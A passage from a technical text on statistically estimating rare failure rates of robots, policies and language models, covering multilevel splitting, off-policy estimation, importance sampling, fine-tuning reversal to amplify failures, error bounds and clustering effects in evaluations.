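The benefit of sampling single steps is easiest to see when failure happens in stages. Suppose a robot arm drops an object only if it first loses its grip, which happens in 1% of runs, and then fails to recover, which happens in 1% of those cases. The failure rate p is then 0.0001, and estimating it to within 10% of its true value at 95% confidence takes 384(1 − p)/p whole runs, or about 3.84 million.

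Now suppose the evaluator can restart the arm from the moment it loses its grip. One set of tests estimates the probability a of losing the grip, another estimates the probability b of not recovering, and the estimate of p is their product. For small errors, the relative variances add up. If each set has n/2 tests, the relative variance of the product is about

(1 − a)/(a n/2) + (1 − b)/(b n/2) = 396/n.

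For n whole runs it is 9,999/n, which is 25 times as large. The same accuracy therefore takes about 152,000 tests, 76,000 at each stage, and many of these are shorter than a whole run.

The sum inside ν² gives the same answer. With γ = 1, losing the grip raises the chance of failure from 0.0001 to 0.01, and the first step contributes a(1 − a)b². The second stage, which runs reach with probability a, contributes a²b(1 − b). The total is 198p². Each sample in that model consists of two tests, so the relative variance is again 396 divided by the number of tests.

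Adding more stages helps, but with diminishing returns. If the same failure rate came from four stages with a probability of 0.1 each, 396 would fall to 144. Eight equal stages would lower it only to 138. Statisticians call the general method multilevel splitting, and *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) traces it to work by Kahn and Harris in 1951.

Without restarts, a cleverer analysis of whole runs doesn't give the same saving. In n whole runs, the estimate of a is the number of lost grips divided by n, and the estimate of b is the number of drops divided by the number of lost grips. Their product is the number of drops divided by n, which is the plain failure fraction.

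Re-analysis can help if the evaluator wants a separate failure rate for each starting point. Cheikhi and Russo (2023), in *On the Statistical Benefits of Temporal Difference Learning*, give the example of 100 versions of a web page that all lead to the same checkout page. If the chance of a sale at checkout doesn't depend on which version the customer saw, the analyst can estimate that chance from all customers together and multiply it by each version's click rate. They prove that the ratio of this method's mean squared error to that of direct averaging approaches a "pooling coefficient", roughly the share of visits to later states that come from runs through the starting point being evaluated. In a simulated process with five states at each of about 120 steps, pooling cut the squared error about fivefold.

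For the overall failure rate, every run counts as coming from the same source, so the coefficient is 1 and there is no gain in the limit. The 25-fold saving for the robot arm comes entirely from being able to restart it.

### Whether restarted tests match real runs

The staged estimate is correct only if the restarted tests resemble real runs. Suppose the evaluator saves the roughly 760 lost grips from the first 76,000 tests and restarts each one 100 times. Some grips will be harder to recover than others. If the recovery failure rate varies between them with a standard deviation of 0.01, equal to its mean, this variation adds 1/760 to the relative variance and widens the margin of error from 10% to about 12%. The estimate is still unbiased because the saved states occur in the same proportions as in real runs.

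Hand-built starting states can cause worse errors. They are often used in tests of dangerous capabilities in AI agents, where the evaluator divides a task, such as acquiring resources on its own, into milestones and starts the agent from a prepared state before each one. In these tests, the rate to estimate is how often the agent succeeds at the dangerous task.

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues reanalysed a published test with four milestones, in which two Gemini 1.0 models each failed all ten attempts at every milestone. If the researchers' assumptions hold, each model's 40 failures imply, with 97.5% confidence, that its chance of passing all four milestones in a row is below 0.00006. Forty failed runs of the whole task would only imply a chance below 0.088, and it would take about 61,000 such runs to lower that bound to 0.00006.

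The result's implications for deployment depend on how the agent recovers from its mistakes. With the same record, the risk of completing the task stays below 1% for up to 185 attempts at single milestones if each failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but for only up to 10 if it keeps its progress.

These figures all assume that each stage succeeds at least as often in deployment as in the prepared tests, whatever has happened earlier in the run. The tests do not check this assumption, and a hidden common cause can make it false. In the robot example, suppose that 1% of objects are slippery, and that the arm always loses its grip on them and never recovers, but handles all other objects perfectly. If the evaluator tests recovery with a fresh random object each time, both stages have a failure rate of 0.01, so the staged estimate is 0.0001. The true failure rate is 0.01, a hundred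 times higher. Restarting from saved states would reveal the problem, because every saved lost grip would involve a slippery object. There is some evidence that staged estimates can also be wrong in practice, though in the opposite direction. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Højmark and colleagues that milestone methods can underestimate how often agents complete whole tasks.

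### Estimating from another policy's logs

Sometimes the evaluator cannot run the new policy and has only records of an older one. Suppose each record contains a situation x, the action a that the old policy took, and whether the result was a failure. Let π₀(a|x) be the old policy's probability of taking that action and π₁(a|x) the new policy's. Multiplying each logged failure by the importance ratio π₁(a|x)/π₀(a|x) and averaging over all records gives an unbiased estimate of the new policy's failure rate.

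Let μ(x, a) be the probability of failure after action a in situation x, and let m(x) be its average over the new policy's actions. The best large-sample variance per record is

v² = Var(m(x)) + E[Σₐ (π₁(a|x)²/π₀(a|x)) μ(x, a)(1 − μ(x, a))].

The first term reflects differences between situations. The second is the outcome variance, averaged over the new policy's actions and weighted by the importance ratio. This second term can be very large when the new policy often takes actions that the old one rarely took.

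For example, suppose there is only one situation. A risky action fails 10% of the time and a safe one never fails. The old policy took the risky action 1% of the time, and the new one takes it 50% of the time, so its failure rate is 0.05. The formula gives v² = (0.25/0.01) × 0.09 = 2.25. The variance of a direct test is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. One direct test is therefore worth about 47 records.

Mou, Wainwright and Bartlett (2022), in *Off-policy estimation of linear functionals*, proved a local minimax bound with this variance for a finite number of records. Under some technical conditions, no method can keep its squared error below a constant times v²/n on all instances near the given one. If there are fewer records than possible situations, the bound has an additional term,

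E[Σₐ (π₁²/π₀) δ²],

where δ is how far the failure probabilities may differ from those of the given instance. Most situations then appear at most once, so the records can't show how the failure probability varies between them. This penalty applies even if outcomes are completely predictable once the situation and action are known. It shrinks if the evaluator can assume some structure, such as similar situations having similar failure probabilities.

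Simple reweighting does not always reach v². If the risky action always failed, v² would be zero, since a single record of each action would reveal its outcome. But the reweighted average would still have a variance of 24.75 per record, because the number of risky actions in the logs varies by chance. *On Minimax Optimal Offline Policy Evaluation* (Li, Munos and Szepesvári, 2014) shows that reweighting can be worse than the best method by an arbitrarily large factor. Estimating a separate failure rate for each action avoids this problem when there are few actions.

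No method can estimate from the logs how often an action fails if the old policy never took it. Let B be a set of such actions, and suppose the new policy takes them with probability π₁(B). The logs would look the same whether these actions always fail or never fail, but the new policy's failure rate differs by π₁(B) between the two cases. Any estimate is therefore off by at least π₁(B)/2 in one of them. If the new policy takes actions in B 10% of the time, the worst-case error is at least 0.05, no matter how many records the logs contain. Li and colleagues prove a general version of this bound.

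The old policy may take the relevant actions, but so rarely that v² is infinite. Mou, Ding and colleagues (2023) show in *Kernel-based off-policy estimation without overlap* that accurate estimates may still be possible if failure probabilities vary smoothly between situations, but the error shrinks more slowly. In one of their examples, the squared error falls like n^(−3/4) instead of 1/n, so halving the typical error takes about 6.3 times as many records rather than 4 times as many. Their simulations closely matched this rate.

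Logs often come from a policy that was being updated as they were collected. Lee and Ma (2024) extend the local bound to this case in *Off-policy estimation with adaptively collected data*, but their bound requires the changing policy to stay close to some fixed one.

### Language-model agents

These theorems assume either a small number of states or single-step decisions. A language-model agent's next action can depend on anything in its transcript, so its state must include the whole transcript, along with the files and programs it is working on. Cheikhi and Russo point out that treating the full history as the state is always valid, but that runs from different starting points then never reach the same state, so pooling gives no benefit.

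Real agents seem to behave this way. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on a benchmark of software bugs. Runs on the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their text and then followed different solution strategies. Testing one step from every state is infeasible for such a system, and ν would be impossible to calculate directly.

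One response is to describe each state by a modest number of features and assume that its value is a weighted sum of them. *Accelerated and instance-optimal policy evaluation with linear function approximation* (Li, Lan and Pananjady, 2021) derives a local bound for this setting and a method that nearly matches it. *Accelerated Distributional Temporal Difference Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) gives a similar large-sample bound for the whole distribution of total rewards, not just the average. But these bounds cover only sampling error. If the features don't capture what makes an agent fail, the estimate will have an error that more samples cannot remove. It isn't clear which features of a transcript would be good enough.

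Staged estimation transfers better because it doesn't need a list of states. The evaluator only needs a rule for recognising a near miss and a way to restore the saved transcript and environment. Restoring them is feasible for an agent working on an isolated computer, but much harder if the agent has sent emails or changed a live website.

Old logs get harder to use as the outputs get longer. If each token (a word or piece of a word) counts as an action, the importance ratio for a whole run is the product of the ratios for all its tokens. Suppose the squared ratio between the model being tested and the model that produced the logs averages only 1.01 per token, and that the ratios are independent. Over 1,000 tokens, the average squared ratio is 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000. The logs can therefore fail to give a useful estimate of the tested model's failure rate even when the two models are almost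 indistinguishable at each token.

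## Sampling where failures are likely

The local bound p(1 − p)/n assumes that the evaluator draws tests at random from the task distribution, so it doesn't apply when the evaluator chooses the inputs. If a coding model only makes mistakes with dates, an evaluator who knows this can use every test on dates and estimate the overall failure rate much more accurately. Choosing the inputs changes the observation model, as restarting a robot arm from a near miss does, and so changes how hard the failure rate is to estimate.

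### Dividing the inputs into groups

Suppose that 1% of inputs fail 10% of the time and the rest never fail. The failure rate is p = 0.001, and the estimate from n random tests has variance 0.000999/n. If the evaluator knows which inputs are in the risky 1% and tests only those, the fraction that fail, multiplied by 0.01, is an unbiased estimate of p. Its variance is 0.01² × 0.1 × 0.9/n = 0.000009/n, which is 111 times smaller. Estimating p with a margin of 10% of its value then takes about 3,500 tests instead of 384,000.

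Stratified sampling is the general version of this. The evaluator divides the inputs into groups called strata and tests nₕ inputs from stratum h. The estimate of p is the average of the strata's observed failure rates, weighted by each stratum's share Wₕ of the task distribution. The variance of the estimate is Σ Wₕ²σₕ²/nₕ, where σₕ² = pₕ(1 − pₕ) is the variance of one test in stratum h and pₕ is that stratum's true failure rate.

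The statistician Jerzy Neyman published the best choice of nₕ in 1934. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

(Σ Wₕσₕ)² ≤ (Σ Wₕ²σₕ²/nₕ) × (Σ nₕ).

The last factor is the total number of tests n, so the variance is at least (Σ Wₕσₕ)²/n. It reaches this minimum when nₕ is proportional to Wₕσₕ, which is called Neyman allocation. A stratum gets more tests the more common it is and the more its results vary. In the example, the safe inputs have σ = 0, so all the tests go to the risky ones. Testing each stratum in proportion to its share would reduce the variance by only 10%, so almost all of the saving comes from moving tests to the risky inputs.

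### Inputs that the evaluator assumes are safe

The 111-fold saving depends on the other 99% of inputs never failing, and tests of the risky 1% provide no evidence about that. Ruling out a failure rate of 0.0001 among the rest, at 95% confidence, takes about 30,000 tests without a failure. An undetected rate of that size would raise p by about 10%, which is the evaluator's entire target margin of error. Including these tests brings the total to about 33,500 and reduces the saving to about 11-fold.

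If the large group does fail at a rate of 0.0001, its Wσ is 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099, while the risky group's is only 0.01 × 0.3 = 0.003. Neyman allocation, the best possible split, then sends 77% of the tests to inputs that almost never fail, and the variance is only 6.6 times smaller than with random testing.

Choosing inputs more cleverly doesn't reduce the 30,000 either, unless the evaluator has some idea where the hidden failures are. Suppose there are a very large number of equally likely inputs, and a random 0.01% of them are failures. Any n inputs the evaluator picks will all miss the failures with probability about 0.9999ⁿ. So for any way of choosing inputs, there is some set of failures that it misses at least that often. Random testing already matches this limit, so without knowledge of where the failures are, no other method has a better worst case.

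### Reweighting tests from another distribution

Importance sampling works without separate groups. The evaluator draws inputs from a proposal distribution Q, under which failures are common, in place of the task distribution P. Each failure on an input z then counts P(z)/Q(z), the same kind of ratio that corrects logs from another policy. If Q makes an input ten times as common, a failure on it counts for a tenth as much. With s(z) as the probability of failure on input z, the average weighted result is

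Σ Q(z) × (P(z)/Q(z)) × s(z) = Σ P(z)s(z) = p,

provided that Q gives some probability to every input that can fail.

The variance of one weighted result is Σ P(z)²s(z)/Q(z) − p². If every input either always fails or never does, the proposal Q(z) = P(z)s(z)/p makes this variance zero. This zero-variance proposal samples only failing inputs, in their original proportions. Every failure then has weight p, so a single test gives the exact answer. Nobody can build this proposal without already knowing p and which inputs fail, but it is the ideal that a practical proposal should approximate.

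If the policy is random, some variance always remains, and the best proposal is proportional to P(z)√s(z). An input that fails 1% of the time should then get a tenth as many tests as an equally common input that always fails. *Importance Sampling and its Optimality for Stochastic Simulation Models* (2017) studies this case for engineering simulators that can give different results on the same input.

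Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the variance in a way that shows how a proposal can go wrong. Relative to p², the variance is

(1/n) × [(1 − r)/r + χ²/r],

where r is the fraction of tests that fail under the proposal and χ² measures how much the mix of failures differs from the original mix. Testing only the risky 1% gives r = 0.1 and χ² = 0, so the relative variance is 9/n, compared with 999/n for random testing. A proposal can have a high r and still be worse than random testing if it mostly produces one kind of failure and neglects another, because χ² can then be enormous. Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*, give the same warning about tests of self-driving cars: hitting failures more often does not necessarily improve the estimate.

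Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) proved in *The sample size required in importance sampling* that, in a fairly general setting, accurate estimation takes about exp(D) samples, where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the target distribution from the proposal. For estimating a failure rate p, the target is the original distribution restricted to failures (*Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations*, 2025). With ordinary random testing, D is ln(1/p), so the rule gives 1/p tests, the number it takes to see one failure on average. Each reduction of 2.3 in D cuts the required number of tests tenfold.

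Evaluators can limit how much a bad proposal increases the variance by using a defensive mixture, which draws a fraction λ of the tests from the original distribution. No weight can then exceed 1/λ, so the variance is at most about 1/λ times that of random testing. With λ = 0.5, a bad proposal can at most roughly double the variance.

### Maths problems that fail on particular numbers

Kim and colleagues used importance sampling on maths problems from their nine templates. They tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, gpt-oss-20b and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite.

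Failures often clustered on a single value of one parameter. On a problem about mixing sugar and water, 86% of Qwen's failures came from versions in which the water part of the ratio was 1, where the model tended to add an unnecessary unit conversion. On a juggling problem, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures involved the fraction 2/7. In one, it calculated 2/7 of 84 as 12 instead of 24. On a problem about harvesting fruit, 81% of Gemini's failures came from versions with a field area of 35. The clustering got stronger as the number of votes per test increased, because voting filters out random slips and leaves the mistakes a model makes consistently.

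To find these values automatically, they used the cross-entropy method, which Reuven Rubinstein introduced in the 1990s. It works as follows:

1. Start with a proposal that makes every value of every parameter equally likely.
2. Draw N versions of the problem from the proposal, run the model on them and keep the failures.
3. Weight each failure by the ratio of its original probability to its probability under the proposal.
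4. For each parameter, work out each value's share of the total weight, and move the proposal a tenth of the way towards those shares. If nothing failed, leave the proposal as it is.
5. After ten rounds, mix the proposal with the original distribution, using λ = 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5, and draw the tests for the final estimate.

Because its steps are small, the method moves away from its starting distribution slowly. Even if every failure in every round has the same parameter value, 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, of the starting distribution remains after ten updates. The proposal also treats the parameters as independent. If the failing combinations are 35 × 43 and 20 × 17, it will waste tests on 35 × 17 and 20 × 43.

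Kim and colleagues measured the saving as the number of tests that random sampling needs, divided by the number that their method needs, for a 99% confidence interval of the same width. These are some of their results at λ = 0.1:

| Model and problem | Votes per test | Estimated failure rate | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, fruit harvest | 4 | 0.87% | 1.1-fold |
| | 8 | 0.13% | 2.8-fold |
| | 16 | 0.095% | 156-fold |
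| Qwen, fish length | 4 | 0.15% | 3.7-fold |
| | 8 | 0.090% | 6.5-fold |
| | 16 | 0.061% | 16-fold |
| Gemini, popcorn | 4 | 5.5% | 1.1-fold |
| | 8 | 3.4% | none |
| | 16 | 2.6% | none |

The 156-fold saving comes from an extreme case. At 16 votes, virtually all of the failures in the paper's statistics involve one field area and one yield, and the failure the paper prints is the multiplication 35 × 43. That combination makes up 1 in 540 versions of the problem, so a failure rate of 0.095% means the model got it wrong about half the time and got almost everything else right. Across the 17 model-template pairs with results at the highest number of votes, the median saving at λ = 0.1 was 4.6-fold.

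### What the 156-fold saving leaves out

Nine of the 27 possible pairs are missing because the model had no failures at 8 votes in the roughly 100,000 versions that Kim and colleagues collected. The method is supposed to help with these most reliable cases, but the proposal can't improve until something fails, so an evaluator starts with random testing and may never get past it. The lowest failure rate they estimated was 0.017%, which is 17 times the "five-nines" rate of 0.001% in their title. Their results therefore show savings for failures that random testing can also find, but not how the method performs at five nines.

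They also saved money by storing 16 to 40 answers from each model to each version and simulating new tests by drawing from them with replacement. They calculated the true failure rate for their checks from a billion tests simulated the same way. So the checks show that the method recovers the failure rate of the stored answers, which may differ from the model's own.

The difference could be large for Qwen, which had 16 stored answers per version. Suppose it gives the same wrong answer to some version 20% of the time. A vote among 16 new answers would fail 0.7% of the time, counting ties as failures. A vote among 16 answers drawn from a store of 16 would fail about 4.2% of the time on average, because the store sometimes contains an unusually high number of wrong answers. Drawing from the store therefore exaggerates the failure rate for versions the model only sometimes gets wrong, but matters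 much less for versions it nearly always gets wrong.

Reusing stored answers also makes a record with no failures look stronger than it is. For pairs with no failures, Kim and colleagues report an upper limit of 0.00053%, which is the 99% limit for a million independent tests. On the template where Qwen had no failures at 16 votes, the stored answers amount to about 100,000 independent votes, which alone would give a limit of 0.0053%, ten times higher.

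To calculate the savings, Kim and colleagues count either the tests used to learn the proposal or the tests used for the final estimate, whichever number is larger, reasoning that the evaluator can reuse the learning tests in the estimate. But early tests come from a poor proposal and add less information. Counting both sets in full would at most halve each saving, so the 156-fold saving would still be at least 78-fold, but savings below twofold could disappear. Kim and colleagues also report the best combination of settings for each pair, chosen after seeing the results, whereas an evaluator would have to choose the settings in advance.

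### Sampling a model's answers

For a fixed prompt, a language model's failures come only from the randomness in its answers, so the evaluator can use a modified version of the model as the proposal. If a fixed grader decides whether each answer is a failure, the zero-variance proposal is, in principle, the original model restricted to failing answers. As with old logs, an answer's weight is a product of one ratio per token, so the weights of long answers can vary widely.

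In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) built proposals by shifting a model's internal activations and mixing the result with the original model. They chose the strength of the shift and the mixture with a version of the cross-entropy method. Their estimates matched direct sampling's with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 0.0001.

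Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, studied models that developers have fine-tuned to avoid a failure. One of their examples is Qwen3-8B fine-tuned to compare secret tokens in a way that takes constant time. It fails if it writes an ordinary comparison, whose running time can leak information. Their proposals form a family indexed by a number α:

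log p_α = log p_M + α(log p_M − log p_N) − log Z,

where p_M and p_N are the next-token probabilities before and after fine-tuning and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. The fine-tuned model is α = −1, the base model is α = 0, and larger values reverse the fine-tuning further and make the failure more common.

ALE first picks a value of α without labelling any answers, by measuring how far the model's output distribution has moved from the base model's. It looks for a range where the logarithm of the failure rate seems to rise in a straight line, before failures become so common that the curve flattens. It then labels one batch of 1,024 answers at that α. In the example, α was 4.5 and 124 answers failed.

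We can estimate the original failure rate from this batch by either reweighting the failures or extending the straight line back to α = −1, which requires the line's slope. The failure rate is the sum of the probabilities of all failing answers, so the slope of its logarithm is the average, over failures, of how fast each failing answer's log-probability changes with α. We can compute these rates of change directly from the model's token probabilities, so one batch gives both a point on the line and its slope.

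Extrapolation gave estimates within a factor of three of the reference values for 37 of 41 targets, where each reference value came from direct sampling with at least five failures. The median estimate was off by a factor of about 1.4, for failure rates as low as 0.00008. Like Kim and colleagues, Reichherzer and colleagues could only check rates that direct sampling can measure. The evidence also comes from one model and short pieces of code.

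An error in the slope matters more the farther we extrapolate. From α = 4.5 to α = −1 is 5.5 units, so a slope error of 0.2 changes the estimate by a factor of e^1.1, or about 3. The line may also bend between these values, and the batch shows the curvature only at its own α. Reweighting doesn't require a straight line, but the batch must contain the failures that matter.

Yang and colleagues estimated much lower probabilities with a method called iterative unalignment. The proposal is a copy of the model with slightly different weights. It is trained to maximize a score that tends to rise as the event becomes more likely, minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. The penalty gets stronger if a few samples start to dominate the importance weights. After training, the evaluator freezes the proposal, draws new samples and reweights them exactly.

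The test events were mostly harmless, such as a given word appearing in the next 50 tokens after "Once upon a time". For these events, the model's next-token probabilities give an accurate reference value even when the word never comes up. For events with probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷ on the small model GPT-2, about 1,100 samples put 95% of estimates within a factor of ten of the true probability, while direct sampling needed 92 million. Even counting the computation used for training, the method needed about 950 times less computation than direct sampling.

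Training takes as much computation for common events as for rare ones, though, and for common events it outweighs the saving from drawing fewer samples. For one three-word sequence with a probability of 0.0026, the method used one-twelfth as many samples as direct sampling but 59 times as much computation. For similar sequences, the two methods used equal computation at a probability between 10⁻⁴ and 3 × 10⁻⁵. More generally, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that the ranking of methods depends on how one measures the resources they use.

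The word tests were also unusually favourable, because the training score was the log-probability of the word that defined the event. An evaluator who wants to know how often an agent deletes important data has no such score and would need a substitute, such as the probability of a delete command. If the substitute leaves out some ways of losing data, training will miss them too, and Yang and colleagues note that their penalty can't restore them.

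### Confident underestimates

In the earlier example, the evaluator tests only the risky 1% of inputs. If the policy actually fails at a rate of 0.001 on the rest, its true failure rate is about 0.002. After 3,500 tests, the evaluator reports 0.001, half the true value, with a margin of 10%. More tests on the risky inputs would shrink the margin without correcting the estimate.

A defensive mixture with λ = 0.1 makes the estimate unbiased, but doesn't solve the problem at this sample size. About 350 of the 3,500 tests now come from the original distribution, and there is a 71% chance that they include no failure outside the risky group. The evaluator then reports about 0.001 again. If one such failure turns up, it has a weight of 10 and raises the estimate to about 0.004, twice the true value. The estimate is right on average only because occasional large overestimates balance many underestimates.

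Reichherzer and colleagues observed this in practice. For one coding task, the direct failure rate was 0.00012, and none of the failing programs in the direct sample appeared among the failures in the ALE batch. Reweighting gave an estimate 77 times too low, with a 95% interval from 0.8% to 2% of the direct rate. Extrapolation gave an estimate 31% too high. When the batch covered nearly all the failing programs, reweighting was usually more accurate, and extrapolation once gave an estimate five times too high.

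They also moved the proposal further from the original model to make failures more common. At two units beyond the chosen α, all 35 estimates in this test were within a factor of three. At three units, one was 283 times too low. A single token sequence had supplied 99.1% of that estimate at the earlier setting, and the new batch did not contain it.

One diagnostic that can catch problems like these is the average weight over all tests, including passes, which should be close to 1. For the evaluator who tests only the risky 1%, it is 0.01, which shows that 99% of the distribution went untested. But if the proposal leaves out just 0.01% of inputs, the average weight is 0.9999, which is too close to 1 to reveal the omission.

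Another common check is the effective sample size of the weights, (Σw)²/Σw², which is low if a few tests dominate the estimate. It only describes the failures in the sample. If the evaluator tests only the risky 1%, all the weights are equal and the effective sample size is at its maximum, even though half of the failures are elsewhere. Yang and colleagues use this measure to adjust their penalty during training, but say it cannot guarantee that the sample covers failures nobody has seen.

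Comparing two methods with different assumptions can expose an error, because if their estimates differ greatly, at least one is wrong. In the coding task above, extrapolation gave an estimate about 100 times higher than reweighting did. Agreement is weaker evidence that the estimates are right, since several methods can err in the same direction. On another task, extrapolation, reweighting and a proposal chosen by the cross-entropy method gave estimates that were 8, 24 and 18 times too low, respectively.

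### Upper bounds that allow for missed failures

The evaluator can calculate an upper bound on the failure rate instead of a point estimate, and the bound stays valid even when the proposal is bad. Arief and colleagues train a neural network to draw a boundary that encloses the failures, even if it also encloses some passes. They then use importance sampling to estimate the probability of the whole enclosed region. If the network is poor, the bound is loose but still correct. The guarantee requires that making the conditions more extreme never turns a failure into a pass, which is plausible for some driving scenarios but hard to imagine for a language model's prompts.

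Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, use a defensive mixture, which needs no such condition. With N tests, they prove that the failure rate is at most

Z̄ + √(2V ln(2/β)/N) + 7 ln(2/β)/(3λ(N − 1))

with probability at least 1 − β, where Z̄ is the weighted estimate and V is the sample variance of the weighted results. The last term allows for failures that the sample may have missed. For the 3,500 tests above, with λ = 0.1 and no failure outside the risky group, the 95% bound is about 0.026. That is 26 times the estimate, which shows how little 350 random tests reveal about the other 99% of inputs.

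One experiment applied the method to a simulated cruise control system, in which a car must brake to avoid the car in front. A simple model supplied a set of supposedly safe starting conditions by assuming that the car could brake at 8 metres per second squared. In the simulation the car could brake at only 3, and it crashed from 0.845% of those conditions. A statistical model trained on simulated runs found that the crashes lay in a thin strip along the edge of the set. With extra tests in that strip, the gap between the bound and the true rate shrank roughly in proportion to 1/N, compared with 1/√N for random testing. The 1/√N term eventually dominates, however, because tests from the original distribution mostly pass and keep V above zero.

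Their second system was a simulated quadrotor drone that had to stay within a range of heights. The learned region missed some of the failures, so they drew only 15% of the tests from it. With a million tests and β = 10⁻⁶, the bound was 0.0138, compared with 0.0143 from random testing and a true rate of about 0.0137. For this mixture, the formula puts the bound at least 0.0002 above the estimate, even with a perfect region, so the estimate was probably slightly below the true rate. The bound was still valid because the other 85% of the tests came from the original distribution and could find failures outside the region.

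## Evaluation samples that are not independent

The bounds so far treat tests as independent draws, but real tests often share something that makes them pass or fail together. Fifty versions of one maths template need the same reasoning steps. Repeated runs of an agent on one task are also related, as are several responses to one prompt. In a long conversation, a model that has agreed to one harmful request may be more likely to agree to the next. Adjacent miles of a test drive have similar weather and traffic. If one judge model grades every test, it can repeat the same mistake on similar answers.

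A cluster is a group of tests that share a source, such as a template. Results from the same cluster partly repeat the same information, so 5,000 tests from 100 templates usually provide less information about the failure rate than 5,000 unrelated tests.

The estimated failure rate also depends on what counts as a test. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) discusses Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, in which 4 of 328 prompts drew a response more harmful than a reference refusal. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, but the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses. If a prompt counts as harmful when at least one of its responses is, there could be 4 to 20 harmful responses, which is a failure rate of 0.24% to 1.2% per response.

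### The design effect

Suppose an evaluation has J independent clusters with m tests each. Each cluster has its own failure rate θ, and the average of θ over all possible clusters is p. The variance of a single test is still p(1 − p), but part of it now comes from differences between clusters. The intracluster correlation is that part's share:

ρ = Var(θ)/(p(1 − p)).

If ρ is 0, all clusters have the same failure rate and the tests are independent. If ρ is 1, the tests in each cluster either all fail or all pass.

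Two tests in the same cluster have covariance Var(θ), which equals ρp(1 − p). The number of failures in one cluster therefore has variance

mp(1 − p) + m(m − 1)ρp(1 − p).

The first term comes from the m tests and the second from the m(m − 1) ordered pairs of tests. Adding up J clusters and dividing by (Jm)² gives

Var(p̂) = [p(1 − p)/(Jm)] × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The second bracket is the design effect, which the survey statistician Leslie Kish described in 1965. Dividing the number of tests by it gives the effective sample size, the number of independent tests that would estimate p equally well:

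effective sample size = Jm/(1 + (m − 1)ρ).

As m grows, the effective sample size approaches J/ρ but never exceeds it. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), for example, language models answered each of 120 prompts 20 times, and ρ was 0.258. The 2,400 answers gave as much information as about 407 independent ones. More answers to the same 120 prompts could not raise the effective sample size above 465.

To get as much information as n₀ independent tests provide, an evaluator needs m = n₀(1 − ρ)/(J − n₀ρ) tests per cluster. If J is n₀ρ or less, no number of tests per cluster is enough. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) derives this limit for a single cluster. With p = 0.1, a margin of 0.01 takes about 3,460 independent tests. If ρ = 0.1, getting the same information takes about 410 templates with 50 variants each, and no number of variants is enough with fewer than 346 templates.

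If one judge grades every test, the whole evaluation is a single cluster. Suppose the failure rates from equally reasonable judges have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. An evaluator who uses only one of these judges has an error of that size even after a million tests. Reducing this error requires more judges or a check against human labels.

### Correlations in real evaluations

Researchers have measured ρ in several kinds of evaluation. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026) tests models on industrial maintenance questions, with about 45 built from each rule. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) studies maths templates and the code repositories behind SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software tasks. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2026) had seven judge models grade each answer ten times.

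*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) ran two models 64 times on each question in GAIA, a benchmark that requires reasoning and tool use. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) ran coding agents on four scientific tasks, with five runs for each of 432 configurations. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) grouped the questions in the knowledge benchmark MMLU-Pro by subject and measured ρ for the difference between two models' results.

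| What the tests share | Source | ρ | Tests per cluster | Design effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maintenance rule | *DiagnosticIQ* | 0.87–0.91 | 45 | about 40 |
| Maths template | Qiu | 0.74 | 10 | 7.7 |
| Answer graded by one judge | Zhang and Martinez | 0.50–0.93 | 10 | 5.5–9.4 |
| GAIA question | Mustahsan and colleagues | 0.30–0.77 | 64 | 20–50 |
| Agent configuration | Wiedmann and colleagues | 0.39–0.46 | 5 | 2.6–2.8 |
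| Code repository | Qiu | 0.034 | 20 | 1.6 |
| Subject (difference between two models) | *Resolution Diagnostics* | 0.001 (median) | 859 | 1.9 |

These values are not strictly comparable. Qiu's 0.74 applies to scores averaged over 16 attempts, which removes some of the randomness within each template. Wiedmann and colleagues measured correlation in scores only for runs that finished. Whether a run finished was also unpredictable, since 42% of configurations finished in some runs but not in others.

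Repeating a judge model's evaluation can add little information. In Zhang and Martinez's task, judge models decided whether an answer agreed with a reference answer. On the balanced half of the data, ten repeated judgments were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. Under the standard prompt, the most correlated judge mostly repeats its first verdict, right or wrong, so doubling the number of judgments to twenty would raise the effective number only from 1.116 to 1.123.

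A small ρ can still matter if the clusters are large. For one pair of models on MMLU-Pro, ρ was 0.036, but with 859 questions per subject the design effect was 31.5. But *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* found almost no effect of clustering in votes from Arena, where people compare chatbots' answers, because the votes rarely share a prompt.

The value of ρ also depends on the policy. On GAIA's hardest level, it was 0.30 for GPT-4o with search, which answered 6.6% of questions correctly, and 0.63 for GPT-5 with search, which answered 44.2% correctly. Mustahsan and colleagues consider a high value desirable because the agent then behaves consistently on each question. But when ρ is high, repeated runs on the same question add little information about the overall failure rate.

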